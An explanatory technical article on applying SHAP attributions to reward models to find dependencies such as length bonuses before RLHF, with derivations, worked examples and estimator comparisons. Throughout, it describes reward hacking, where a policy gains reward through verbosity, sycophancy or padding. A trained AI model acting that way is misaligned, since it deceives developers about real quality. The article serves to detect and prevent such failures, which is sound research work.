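# Using SHAP to find problematic dependencies in reward models before reinforcement learning

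## What is a reward model, and how does reinforcement learning amplify its errors?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and predicts the response's quality as a single score. Developers usually train it on human judgements about which of two responses is better. They then use reinforcement learning to train a language model, called the policy, to write responses that get higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is vulnerable to errors in the score. If the score rises with length as well as with quality, training will make the policy's responses longer as well as better. Developers can look for such faults before reinforcement learning starts by using SHAP, a method from game theory that splits a predicted score into contributions from measurable properties of the response.

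RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Developers now combine it with fine-tuning on example answers and with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). They still use reward models for qualities that no program can check, including tone, style and much of what people mean by helpfulness, where the score can only be a proxy for what the developer wants.

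### How comparisons become a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. To make a pair, a developer has a language model that can already follow instructions write two responses to the same prompt. A human labeller then marks the preferred response as chosen, and the other is rejected. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sped this up for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time, then split each ranking into every possible pair, so four responses gave six pairs and nine gave 36. Their reward-model data covered 33,000 training prompts. Public datasets can also be large. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used 57,900 pairs from one dataset and 137,000 from another.

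Labellers often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The project's reward models predicted the choices of labellers who had supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 69.6%. Even a label that labellers agree on can be wrong, because they may reward confidence in a wrong answer, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a weakness of preference data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) adds that a labeller weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, but the dataset records only which response won. Without the labeller's reasons, a superficial pattern such as "longer is better" may fit the data nearly as well as the true ones.

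The usual bridge from wins to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score r, and that the probability of a labeller preferring response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

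The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% probability that a labeller prefers A, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers A.

The reward model itself is commonly a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number at the end of the response. For each preference pair, the training program computes both scores and then the loss:

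loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores two points lower. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. The push from each pair is proportional to the probability the model currently gives to the wrong outcome, so badly ordered pairs have the most influence.

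This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues used this to set the average score of their human-written answers to zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged. A score of 3 therefore means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

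The loss also doesn't account for why labellers preferred a response. If the longer response wins in 60% of pairs, and nothing else the model has learned explains this, adding a small bonus for length will lower the loss. This is true whether the labellers wanted long answers or the long answers happened to contain more of what they wanted.

### Indicators, dependencies and reward hacking

An indicator is a measurable property of a response, such as its length. Oprea and Bâra use four indicators: length, a toxicity score, whether the response contains a refusal, and how similar the prompt and response are in meaning. Verhoeven and colleagues measured 84 for each response, including 28 for emotion and three for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

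A dependency is a systematic relation between an indicator and the predicted score. Developers want many of these dependencies, such as a lower score for abusive language. A dependency is problematic when it raises or lowers the score for a reason the developer does not want the score to reflect. Whether a dependency is problematic depends on the system's purpose, so statistics alone cannot settle the question. For example, a higher score for longer responses might suit a system that drafts technical manuals but harm one that answers questions over the telephone.

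Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure. Verhoeven and colleagues regard several common complaints about chat models as signs of it, including verbosity, excessive agreement and heavy formatting. They also note that the source of these behaviours remains unclear, so verbosity alone does not prove that a reward model is faulty.

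### The reinforcement learning step

During reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The best-known algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). No human judges the responses, so an error in the reward model enters the training signal uncorrected.

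Developers know that the scores are less reliable for responses unlike those in the preference data. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The measure of movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: take the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old probability, and average this over the responses that the new policy writes. The quantity to maximise is then

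average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

The number β sets how strongly the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). A smaller β lets the policy move further from that point to increase its reward. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty also keeps the responses varied, because without it the policy might produce only a few high-scoring answers.

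This objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best possible policy gives each response the probability

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and *EXACT* (2026) sets it out in full. One takes the derivative of the objective with respect to each response's probability, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and sets it to zero. The result is that log(new probability / old probability) equals reward/β plus a constant. Because the objective is strictly concave, there is no other maximum.

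Reinforcement learning can turn a mild preference into a strong one. If one response's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 62% of labellers would choose it. With β = 0.1, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response against the other by exp(0.5/0.1), which is about 148. The policy then writes the lower-reward response far less often than before, although 38% of labellers would have chosen it. The odds are multiplied by the same factor whether the 0.5 came from better reasoning or from an extra paragraph.

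### A worked example with length

Suppose that a reward model has learned the following rule:

reward = quality + 0.2 × length

Both quantities are standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the starting policy's responses. We also assume that they are independent, that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that β = 0.1.

Before training, length looks unimportant because it accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the reward. Quality contributes 1 to the variance and length contributes 0.2² = 0.04, so length's share is 0.04/1.04.

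In the formula for the best policy, the factor exp(reward/β) becomes exp(10 × quality) × exp(2 × length). Quality and length are independent, so we can treat length separately. Its starting distribution is proportional to exp(−length²/2). Multiplying this by exp(2 × length) gives, up to a constant, exp(−(length − 2)²/2), which is the same bell curve centred at 2. Average length has therefore risen by two standard deviations. If the starting responses averaged 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, the new average is 300 words.

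Under these assumptions, the average of an indicator shifts by its weight divided by β. The table gives the shift for a weight of 0.2.

| β | Rise in average length, in standard deviations | Share of starting responses shorter than the new average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 4 | over 99.99% |

These values of β are meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

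By the same rule, quality should rise by 1/0.1 = 10 standard deviations, five times as much as length, which looks like a good trade in theory. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If reward is the sum of true utility and an independent error, and extreme values of both are rare enough, then true utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. But the theorem requires utility to have no upper bound.

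The quality of real answers has a limit, or something close to one. Once an answer to a simple factual question is correct and clear, little is left to improve. A response ten standard deviations above average in quality would turn up about once in 10²³ samples from the starting policy, and for most prompts it probably does not exist. By contrast, a response two standard deviations longer than average turns up about once in 44 samples, and a policy can lengthen almost any response by adding another paragraph.

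When quality has a ceiling, length makes up a much larger share of the change from training. Suppose no response can be more than two standard deviations better than the starting average. With β = 0.1, average quality then rises by about 1.9 standard deviations, while length still rises by 2 because the ceiling doesn't affect the length term. Length has moved about as far as quality, even though it accounts for only 4% of the variance in reward. Halving β to 0.05 adds less than 0.1 to quality and another 2 to length, so nearly all the further change is reward hacking.

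### How far the example holds

Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found the scores approximately normal, so the normal distribution is a reasonable first approximation for rewards, at least in this check. Their result applies to the total reward, not to length. Length cannot fall below zero and has a maximum in any real system, so a rise of four standard deviations in length deserves less trust than a rise of two.

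The independence assumption is harder to defend, and the same paper suggests that real reward models violate it. If quality and length have a correlation c among the starting responses, and the two are jointly normal with no ceiling on quality, the rise in length becomes (0.2 + c)/β. A correlation of 0.1 raises the shift from two standard deviations to three, and a correlation of −0.2 cancels it. Length can therefore increase even when the reward model contains no length bonus, because better answers tend to be longer. A developer who sees responses growing cannot tell from that alone whether the cause is a length bonus or this correlation.

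*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general result that doesn't assume a normal distribution. Under the best policy, the average of any behaviour changes by the covariance between that behaviour and exp(reward/β) among the starting policy's responses, divided by Z. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger β there means stronger optimisation.) When optimisation is weak, this change is close to the covariance between the behaviour and the reward, divided by β. In the length example, that is again 0.2/0.1.

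The result also limits what a developer can infer from average rewards. Reinforcement learning will not change how often a behaviour appears if the starting policy always or never shows it, because there is no variation to select from. Strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring outputs, so a behaviour with a lower average reward can still spread if a few rare instances of it score extremely well.

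All of this describes the best possible policy, which a real training run only approaches. PPO and similar algorithms optimise approximations of the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) acknowledges, and every run stops after a limited number of steps. The two standard deviations therefore indicate the direction and rough size of the effect, but they are not a forecast for any particular model.

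### Why inspect the reward model first

Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal a term like this one. In the example, the flawed reward ranks about 94% of randomly drawn pairs the same way as quality alone would. Labellers agree only about 73% of the time, so the few per cent of pairs it misorders are hard to distinguish from labelling noise.

Inspecting the reward model before reinforcement learning lets a developer find errors such as the length bonus while they are easier to fix. At that stage the bonus is only in the reward model. The developer can test for it, for instance by scoring the same response with and without a paragraph of padding, and then change the preference data or correct the score. After reinforcement learning, the bonus has also shaped the policy, and removing its effect may require repeating the procedure, which Lambert describes as far more costly than simple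 fine-tuning on instructions.

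## How does a Shapley value divide a predicted score among indicators?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a reward model's score among indicators such as length and tone, including effects that indicators produce jointly. The score itself does not show how much each indicator contributed. A developer could read the contributions off the model if each indicator added a fixed amount, but trained models are rarely that simple. For example, a model might reward length more in accurate answers than in inaccurate ones, and the extra reward then belongs to length and accuracy together.

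### From a game to a score

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 for games in which players cooperate and share the proceeds. A function v gives the amount that each possible set of players can secure by working together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines a player's value as the average amount by which v rises when that player joins, if players join one at a time and all orders are equally likely. In one of his examples, several peasants farm a landowner's field. A peasant who joins before the landowner adds nothing, because there is no land to work. When the landowner joins, the amount added is the whole crop that the peasants already there can grow.

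In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied the rule to machine-learning models and called the result SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. The players are now the model's inputs, here the indicators. The value v(S) of a set of indicators S is the expected prediction when only the indicators in S are known.

To estimate v(S), a program keeps the response's own values for the indicators in S, fills in the others from background data, usually a sample of other responses, and averages the predictions. There are two ways to fill in the absent indicators, and they can give different results if indicators are correlated. When S is empty, v(S) is the average prediction over the background data, called the base value. When S contains every indicator, v(S) is the response's own predicted score.

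The Shapley value of indicator i among n indicators is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of indicators in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can be ordered in |S|! ways and the indicators after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, out of n! orders in total. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i becomes known.

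### A worked example

Suppose that a reward model follows this rule:

score = 1 + 2A + L + A×L − 0.5P

A is 1 if the response is accurate, L is 1 if it is long, and P is 1 if it contains padding. Each is 0 otherwise. The term A×L adds a point only when a response is both accurate and long. The background is a single response with all three indicators at 0, so the base value is 1.

A response with all three indicators at 1 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 4.5. To divide the 3.5 points above the base value, we need v for every set:

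| Known indicators | v |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| A | 3 |
| L | 2 |
| P | 0.5 |
| A and L | 5 |
| A and P | 2.5 |
| L and P | 1.5 |
| A, L and P | 4.5 |

Three indicators can join in six orders. In the order A, L, P, the prediction goes from 1 to 3 when A joins, to 5 when L joins, and to 4.5 when P joins.

| Order | Added by A | Added by L | Added by P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, L, P | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
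| A, P, L | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| P, A, L | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| L, A, P | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| L, P, A | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| P, L, A | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The score is therefore 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The point from A×L goes to whichever of A and L joins later. Each joins after the other in three of the six orders, so each receives half a point on average. P makes the same difference wherever it joins.

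### The four properties

The Shapley value is the only rule with the following four properties.

Efficiency means that the contributions add up to the score minus the base value, so a developer who sees a score of 4.5 can account for all of it.

Symmetry means that two indicators receive equal contributions if adding one changes the prediction by the same amount as adding the other, for every set of indicators that contains neither. The indicators' names and column order don't affect their contributions.

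The null player property gives zero to an indicator that never changes the prediction, whatever else is known.

Additivity applies when a score is the sum of two others. If a developer adds a helpfulness score to a safety score, length's contribution to the total is the sum of its contributions to the two scores.

Shapley's 1953 paper had only three axioms, which Sobolev sets out in *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. In this version, the efficiency axiom applies to any group of players that determines the result on its own, so it already implies that a null player gets nothing.

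The worked example shows why these properties determine the Shapley values uniquely. The score is the base value plus four terms: 2A, L, A×L and −0.5P. By additivity, we can treat each term as a separate game. L and P are null players in the game 2A, so A gets the full 2. Likewise, L gets all of the L term and P gets all of the −0.5P term. In the game A×L, P is a null player and A and L are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give A and L 0.5 each. Adding these up again gives 2.5 for A, 1.5 for L and −0.5 for P, without going through any orders. Any game with finitely many players can be written as a sum of terms of this kind, and a term that needs k players is split equally among them.

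Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a different list of properties. One of those properties, consistency, matters when comparing two reward models. If an indicator changes the prediction by at least as much in the second model as in the first, whichever other indicators are known, its contribution cannot be smaller in the second. Two standard importance measures, gain and split count, are not consistent. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with two small decision trees for disease risk. They gave cough a larger effect in the second tree, but both measures assigned it less importance there.

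In a study from the same paper, 34 people divided a 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough, in a model where only the combination of the two was dangerous. Equal shares were the most popular answer, which is modest support for calling an equal split of a joint effect fair. But this result doesn't help a developer judge whether a joint effect is a problem. In the worked example, the developer might want to reward length in accurate answers and object only to a long answer gaining a point when it is wrong.

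SHAP interaction values separate each indicator's own effect from its share of every pairwise effect. With the all-zero background, length's Shapley value of 1.5 splits into 1 from length alone and 0.5 from its interaction with accuracy. The 1 is the amount length adds to the predicted score of an inaccurate answer.

### What the background data change

The contributions measure a departure from the background, so changing the background changes them even if the model stays the same. Suppose that half of the background responses are accurate, half are long and a fifth contain padding, with the three properties independent of one another. The base value becomes 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.1 = 2.65. The response still scores 4.5, but accuracy now contributes 1.375, length 0.875 and padding −0.4.

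Length contributes less because the typical background response already has some of the length bonus. A short response now receives a negative contribution for length, instead of the zero it received with the all-zero background. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the all-zero background gives contributions relative to an inaccurate, short response without padding, while the new one gives them relative to the average of a population. For a check before reinforcement learning, a sample from the starting policy is a natural background, because training will move responses away from that population. Whichever background is used, a reported contribution means little without a description of the background data.

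### Dividing the difference between two responses

Developers train a reward model on differences between scores, so explaining the difference between two scores is often more useful than explaining either one alone. Because Shapley values are additive, each indicator's contribution to the difference is its contribution to the first score minus its contribution to the second, provided both explanations use the same background data. The base value is then the same for both scores and cancels.

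A response that is accurate, short and free of padding scores 3, which is 1.5 less than the response that scored 4.5. With the all-zero background, the short response's contributions are 2 for accuracy and 0 for length and padding. Subtracting these from the other response's contributions divides the 1.5 difference into 0.5 for accuracy, 1.5 for length and −0.5 for padding.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, these numbers are contributions to the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first response. If the first response leads by 1.5, the model predicts that 82% of labellers would prefer it. Length multiplies the odds by exp(1.5), or about 4.5, and padding multiplies them by 0.61.

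The 0.5 for accuracy may look odd, since both responses are accurate. It is accuracy's half of the A×L term, which only the long response earns. The base value has cancelled, but the background still affects how the joint effect is divided:

| Background | Accuracy | Length | Padding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero response | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Mixed population described above | 0.25 | 1.75 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
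| The lower-scoring response | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The last row uses the lower-scoring response as the background. Accuracy then has the same value whether it is known or absent, so it is a null player and its Shapley value is zero. This background is probably the best choice for explaining why one particular response scored higher than another. A common background is better for comparing many pairs.

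The three rows would match if the model had no interactions. For a linear model with independent indicators, Lundberg and Lee define an indicator's contribution as its weight times the difference between its value and its background average. Subtracting the contributions for two responses in a pair cancels the background average and leaves the weight times the difference between the indicator's values in the two responses.

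### Why exact calculation becomes expensive

Each indicator can be known or absent, so n indicators form 2ⁿ sets, and the formula requires v for every set. The three indicators in the example form eight sets, and the four that Oprea and Bâra use form 16, which are easy to evaluate. But the 84 that Verhoeven and colleagues measured form about 2 × 10²⁵, and a computer that evaluated a billion sets per second would need about 600 million years for one response. Each evaluation also averages predictions over the background data, so 100 background responses require 100 predictions per set.

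There are three common ways around this.

A program can estimate an indicator's Shapley value by drawing random orders, adding the indicators one by one in each order, and averaging the changes in the score when that indicator is added. In the worked example, accuracy adds 2 or 3 with equal probability, so the estimate from a single order has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error falls to 0.05 with 100 orders and to 0.005 with 10,000.

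Some methods need fewer predictions because they use every sampled set to estimate the Shapley values of all the indicators at once. According to *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), the variance of one such method depends on the size of v, while the variance of the simpler method depends on how much v changes when an indicator is added. This could matter for reward models, because their scores have no natural zero. Estimates could be much noisier for a model whose scores all lie near 20 than for one whose scores lie near 0, even if the two rank responses identically. Subtracting the base value from the scores first would remove most of the extra noise.

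**KernelSHAP.** Lundberg and Lee's method turns the calculation into a regression. It looks for one number per indicator such that the numbers for the members of each set add up, as nearly as possible, to v(S) minus the base value. The numbers for all the indicators must add up exactly to the score minus the base value. If the squared errors have the right weights, the solution is the Shapley value. For a set of s indicators the weight is

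(n − 1) / [ (number of sets of size s) × s × (n − s) ]

The regression gives the most weight to very small and very large sets. With ten indicators, a set of one gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. In the three-indicator example, all six intermediate sets have equal weight, and the regression gives exactly 2.5, 1.5 and −0.5. It is off by 0.5 on four of the six sets because a simple sum can't reproduce the interaction, but the errors balance across the indicators.

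KernelSHAP saves time by fitting this regression to a sample of sets. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes how it draws a set size, with sizes near 1 and n − 1 the most likely, then draws a random set of that size and evaluates it. It repeats this until it has enough sets, then solves the regression once. The paper's implementation drew 20,000 sets. With 14 indicators or fewer, there are fewer than 20,000 possible sets, so evaluating all of them would take less work and leave no sampling error.

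Recent work has mostly changed how the sets are drawn. Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, solves the same regression but gives every set size an equal chance, as *PolySHAP* (2026) explains. *PolySHAP* itself adds interaction terms to the regression. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, Leverage SHAP needs at most on the order of n(log n)² sets, compared with n(log n)⁴ for KernelSHAP. *Adalina* (2026), however, finds the same order, n log n, for both ways of sampling in an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP, and proposes an estimator that removes the log n factor. These upper limits show that the number of sets needed can grow almost in proportion to the number of indicators instead of doubling with each one, but they don't establish which method would be most accurate on a given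 reward model.

**TreeSHAP** works only for decision trees and sums of trees, which developers often use as surrogates for a reward model that takes text as input. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a response is longer than 200 words, and gives a prediction at the end of each path. At each test, TreeSHAP follows the response's own branch if the relevant indicator is known. Otherwise, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each one.

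Repeating this for every set would take time proportional to T × L × 2ᴹ, for T trees with up to L end points each and M indicators. TreeSHAP goes through each tree once and tracks the proportion of sets of each size that reach each end point. This takes time proportional to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. In the 2018 paper by Lundberg and colleagues, explaining one prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 inputs took 0.08 seconds.

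TreeSHAP's results also have no sampling error. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimated that low-variance sampling on one medical dataset, with 10,745 hospital visits and 333 inputs, would take almost two days of processor time for ordinary contributions and over three years for interaction values. But TreeSHAP's results are exact only for the trees, so they can misdescribe a reward model that the trees imitate badly. Anyone using TreeSHAP should also report how it filled in absent indicators. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that it can use either the training examples in the tree's branches or a separate reference dataset.

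Another option is to train a neural network to predict the contributions directly. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) builds on FastSHAP, an earlier method of this kind. The network's outputs may not add up to the right total, so a final step spreads the discrepancy equally over the inputs. Training takes time, but each later explanation takes little computation, which makes the approach attractive for very large datasets.

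### Reading the plots

A waterfall plot explains one score by starting at the base value, adding a bar for each indicator, and ending at the prediction. For the worked example, it would start at 1, rise to 3.5 with accuracy, rise to 5 with length, and fall to 4.5 with padding. The levels in between are not predictions. A response that is accurate but short and free of padding scores 3, but the plot reaches 3.5 after accuracy because that bar includes half of the interaction.

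The plot also doesn't explain why the bars have the sizes they do. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) raises this objection to a display that splits a mortality prediction of 4 into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2. It argues that without a reason for each number, the user has a black-box explanation of a black-box prediction. The objection is fair if the goal is to understand the model's reasoning, but a developer looking for a length bonus only needs a reason to run a test, and a large bar for length provides one.

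A beeswarm plot shows many responses at once. Each indicator has a row, and each response is a dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position shows the indicator's contribution, and its colour shows the indicator's value, usually from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up where many responses have similar contributions. If the row for length has red dots on the right and blue dots on the left, longer responses receive higher contributions from length. A long tail on one side suggests a rare but large effect. Lundberg and colleagues (2019) found such tails for many medical tests in their mortality data, nearly always towards higher risk.

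A dependence plot shows one indicator's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. A steady slope suggests a bonus that grows with the indicator, and a bend suggests a threshold. Vertical spread at a single value suggests interactions with other indicators. In the mortality model, for example, a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. In the worked example, with its all-zero background, long responses would form two groups of dots, with accurate responses at 1.5 and inaccurate ones at 1. Colouring the dots by accuracy would show that the two groups differ in accuracy.

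Mean absolute SHAP summarizes each indicator's contributions across responses as one number. It averages their absolute values because positive and negative contributions can cancel. In a linear model whose background data are the same responses being explained, the signed average is zero for every indicator, however strong its effect.

Mean absolute SHAP loses the direction of an effect and mixes its size with how often it occurs. Suppose a refusal lowers a response's score by 3 points, 2% of responses contain one, and refusal contributes nothing to the scores of the rest. Its mean absolute SHAP is 0.06. An indicator that moves every score up or down by 0.2 would rank more than three times as high, although a refusal, when it occurs, can reverse the order of far more pairs of closely matched responses. A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP should therefore come with a beeswarm plot.

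Mean absolute SHAP also differs from a share of variance. In the earlier length example, where the weights are 1 for quality and 0.2 for length, mean absolute SHAP is about 0.80 for quality and 0.16 for length. Length therefore has 17% of the total, but only 4% of the variance, because variance squares the weights. Mean absolute SHAP keeps the five-to-one ratio between the weights. Length's weight, not its share of the variance, determined how far reinforcement learning moved it.

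## How can indicators explain a reward model that reads text?

SHAP divides a score among a model's inputs, but most reward models take text as input, so a program can't treat length or tone as a separate input that is known or absent. Developers can handle this in three ways. They can build a reward model that takes indicators as its inputs. They can keep the reward model as it is, fit a simpler model that predicts its scores from indicators, and explain the simpler model. Or they can skip indicators and divide the score among the words of the response.

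### Measuring the indicators

The indicators that are easiest to compute come from rules. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), for example, measures length by counting the characters in a response. A rule always gives the same result for the same text, but the indicator may measure something narrower than its name suggests. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (Hemenway and Wolfe, 2026) uses rules for most of its 61 indicators of school essays. Its "average word frequency" depends only on average word length, and it approximates the number of clauses in a sentence by counting verbs.

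Classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples, are useful for detecting properties that are hard to define by rule, such as toxicity. They work best on text that resembles their training examples. A classifier trained on social-media posts might flag a medical answer as toxic because it quotes a patient's swearing.

Developers can use a language model to measure subtler properties. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors* had GPT-4o rate from 0 to 10 how much a response agrees with or flatters the user. A language model can also propose the indicators. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) had an expensive model write about 90 definitions at a time, each with a name, a description and a fixed list of values. A cheaper model then read each text and picked a value from the list, which took 30 minutes for 80,000 texts. They predicted outcomes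 such as whether a crowdfunding project would succeed, but the same method would work for responses to prompts.

### Building the score from indicators

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, built a reward model from 13 questions about each response, such as whether it is factual, repetitive or too long. A language model answers each question with a number. The developers standardise these ratings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fit one weight per rating by logistic regression on preference pairs:

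P(A preferred to B) = σ( sum over ratings of weight × [rating of A − rating of B] )

A response's score is the sum of its weighted ratings. SHAP adds almost nothing here because, with the training data as background, each contribution is the weight times the standardised rating. For example, if "too long" had a weight of −0.4, a rating 1.5 standard deviations above average would lower the response's score by 0.6 points.

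Go and colleagues found that this small model performed well. They compared it with a conventional reward model using best-of-n sampling (with n = 16), in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A separate language model, Claude 2, then judged the picks against random responses from the same set. The table gives the share of comparisons that the picks won on two public datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP.

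| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by GPT-3.5, combined linearly | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Ratings by Flan-T5-XL, combined linearly | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Conventional reward model based on Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |

The two Flan-T5-XL rows are the fairer comparison because they use the same language model. The gap is large on HH-RLHF, but on SHP it is smaller than the standard error of either figure. The GPT-3.5 figures come from a single run.

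Go and colleagues also tested for reward hacking. They used an existing reward model as a known target, had it supply all the preference labels, and trained both kinds of model to imitate it. As n grew, both models' scores for their picks diverged from the target's scores, but the gap was smaller for the model built from ratings. That model has only 14 weights (the 13 ratings plus length), which leaves little room to learn accidental patterns in the training data. The result is encouraging but limited, because the test used a small language model and selection instead of reinforcement learning.

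The developer's list of questions limits what this kind of model can reward. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) replaced the hand-written questions with features that a program found in the data. It reports similar performance with the same number of features and better performance with more.

A larger problem is that the ratings remain unexplained. A high weight on "helpfulness" does not show why the language model rated a response as helpful. If it rates longer answers as more helpful, the reward contains a length bonus that any table of contributions will list under helpfulness.

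Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 ratings from the text, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A separate gating network takes the prompt and outputs a non-negative coefficient for each rating, with the coefficients adding up to one. Safety can therefore count for more on a prompt that invites a dangerous answer than on a request for help with algebra.

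Most of the ratings turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity, and non-negative coefficients cannot cancel a bias that nearly all the ratings share. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others:

score = sum over ratings i of gᵢ(prompt) × [rᵢ − λᵢ × r(verbosity)]

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity in a public dataset called UltraFeedback.

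For a single prompt, the coefficients gᵢ are fixed, so the difference between two responses' scores splits exactly into one part per rating. But the correction removes the dependence on length only on average over the dataset. The corrected score could still rise with length for advice and fall with length for arithmetic, even if its overall correlation with length were zero. A developer should therefore check the relation with length separately for different kinds of prompt.

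ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the right response. The conventional 8-billion-parameter model it started from scored 83.6, and a 340-billion-parameter model scored 89.3. ArmoRM had received extra training data, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from its structure. Still, the result shows that a reward model can expose its ratings without losing accuracy.

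*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for fixed weights on the grounds that the gating network's several nonlinear layers hide the relative importance of the ratings. This objection is only partly right, because a developer can read the coefficients for any prompt but cannot easily tell why they change between prompts. Listing the average coefficients for each type of prompt would give much of the overview that fixed weights provide.

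Indicators can also be combined with a conventional text model, as Oprea and Bâra did with their four, so that both contribute to predicting the preference. The text part can still pick up the same properties as the indicators. A small contribution from the length indicator therefore doesn't show that the model ignores length, because the text part may account for the rest of the length bonus. Barlier and Skrlj's results suggest that indicators leave out useful information. On all three of their datasets, they got the best predictions by combining the language model's categories with word counts and numerical representations of the text.

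### Fitting a surrogate

Most developers already have a reward model and don't want to rebuild it. They can fit a surrogate instead:

1. Collect responses, preferably from the starting policy, and score them with the reward model.
2. Measure the indicators for each response.
3. Fit a simpler model, such as a set of decision trees, that predicts the reward model's scores from the indicators.
4. Measure how well it predicts the scores of responses that it was not fitted to.
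5. Apply SHAP to the surrogate.

The human labels play no part in this. The surrogate's target is the reward model's score, right or wrong. Step 4 measures fidelity, usually as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between the scores and their average)

An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces every score, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than predicting the average score every time. If R² is low, the SHAP values explain the surrogate's scores but not the reward model's.

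A surrogate with high fidelity can still miss a dependency. In the earlier example with a length weight of 0.2, length accounted for 4% of the variance in the reward. A surrogate that captured quality perfectly but had no length indicator would reach an R² of 0.96. Its SHAP values would not reveal the length term, even though that term lengthened the average response by two standard deviations.

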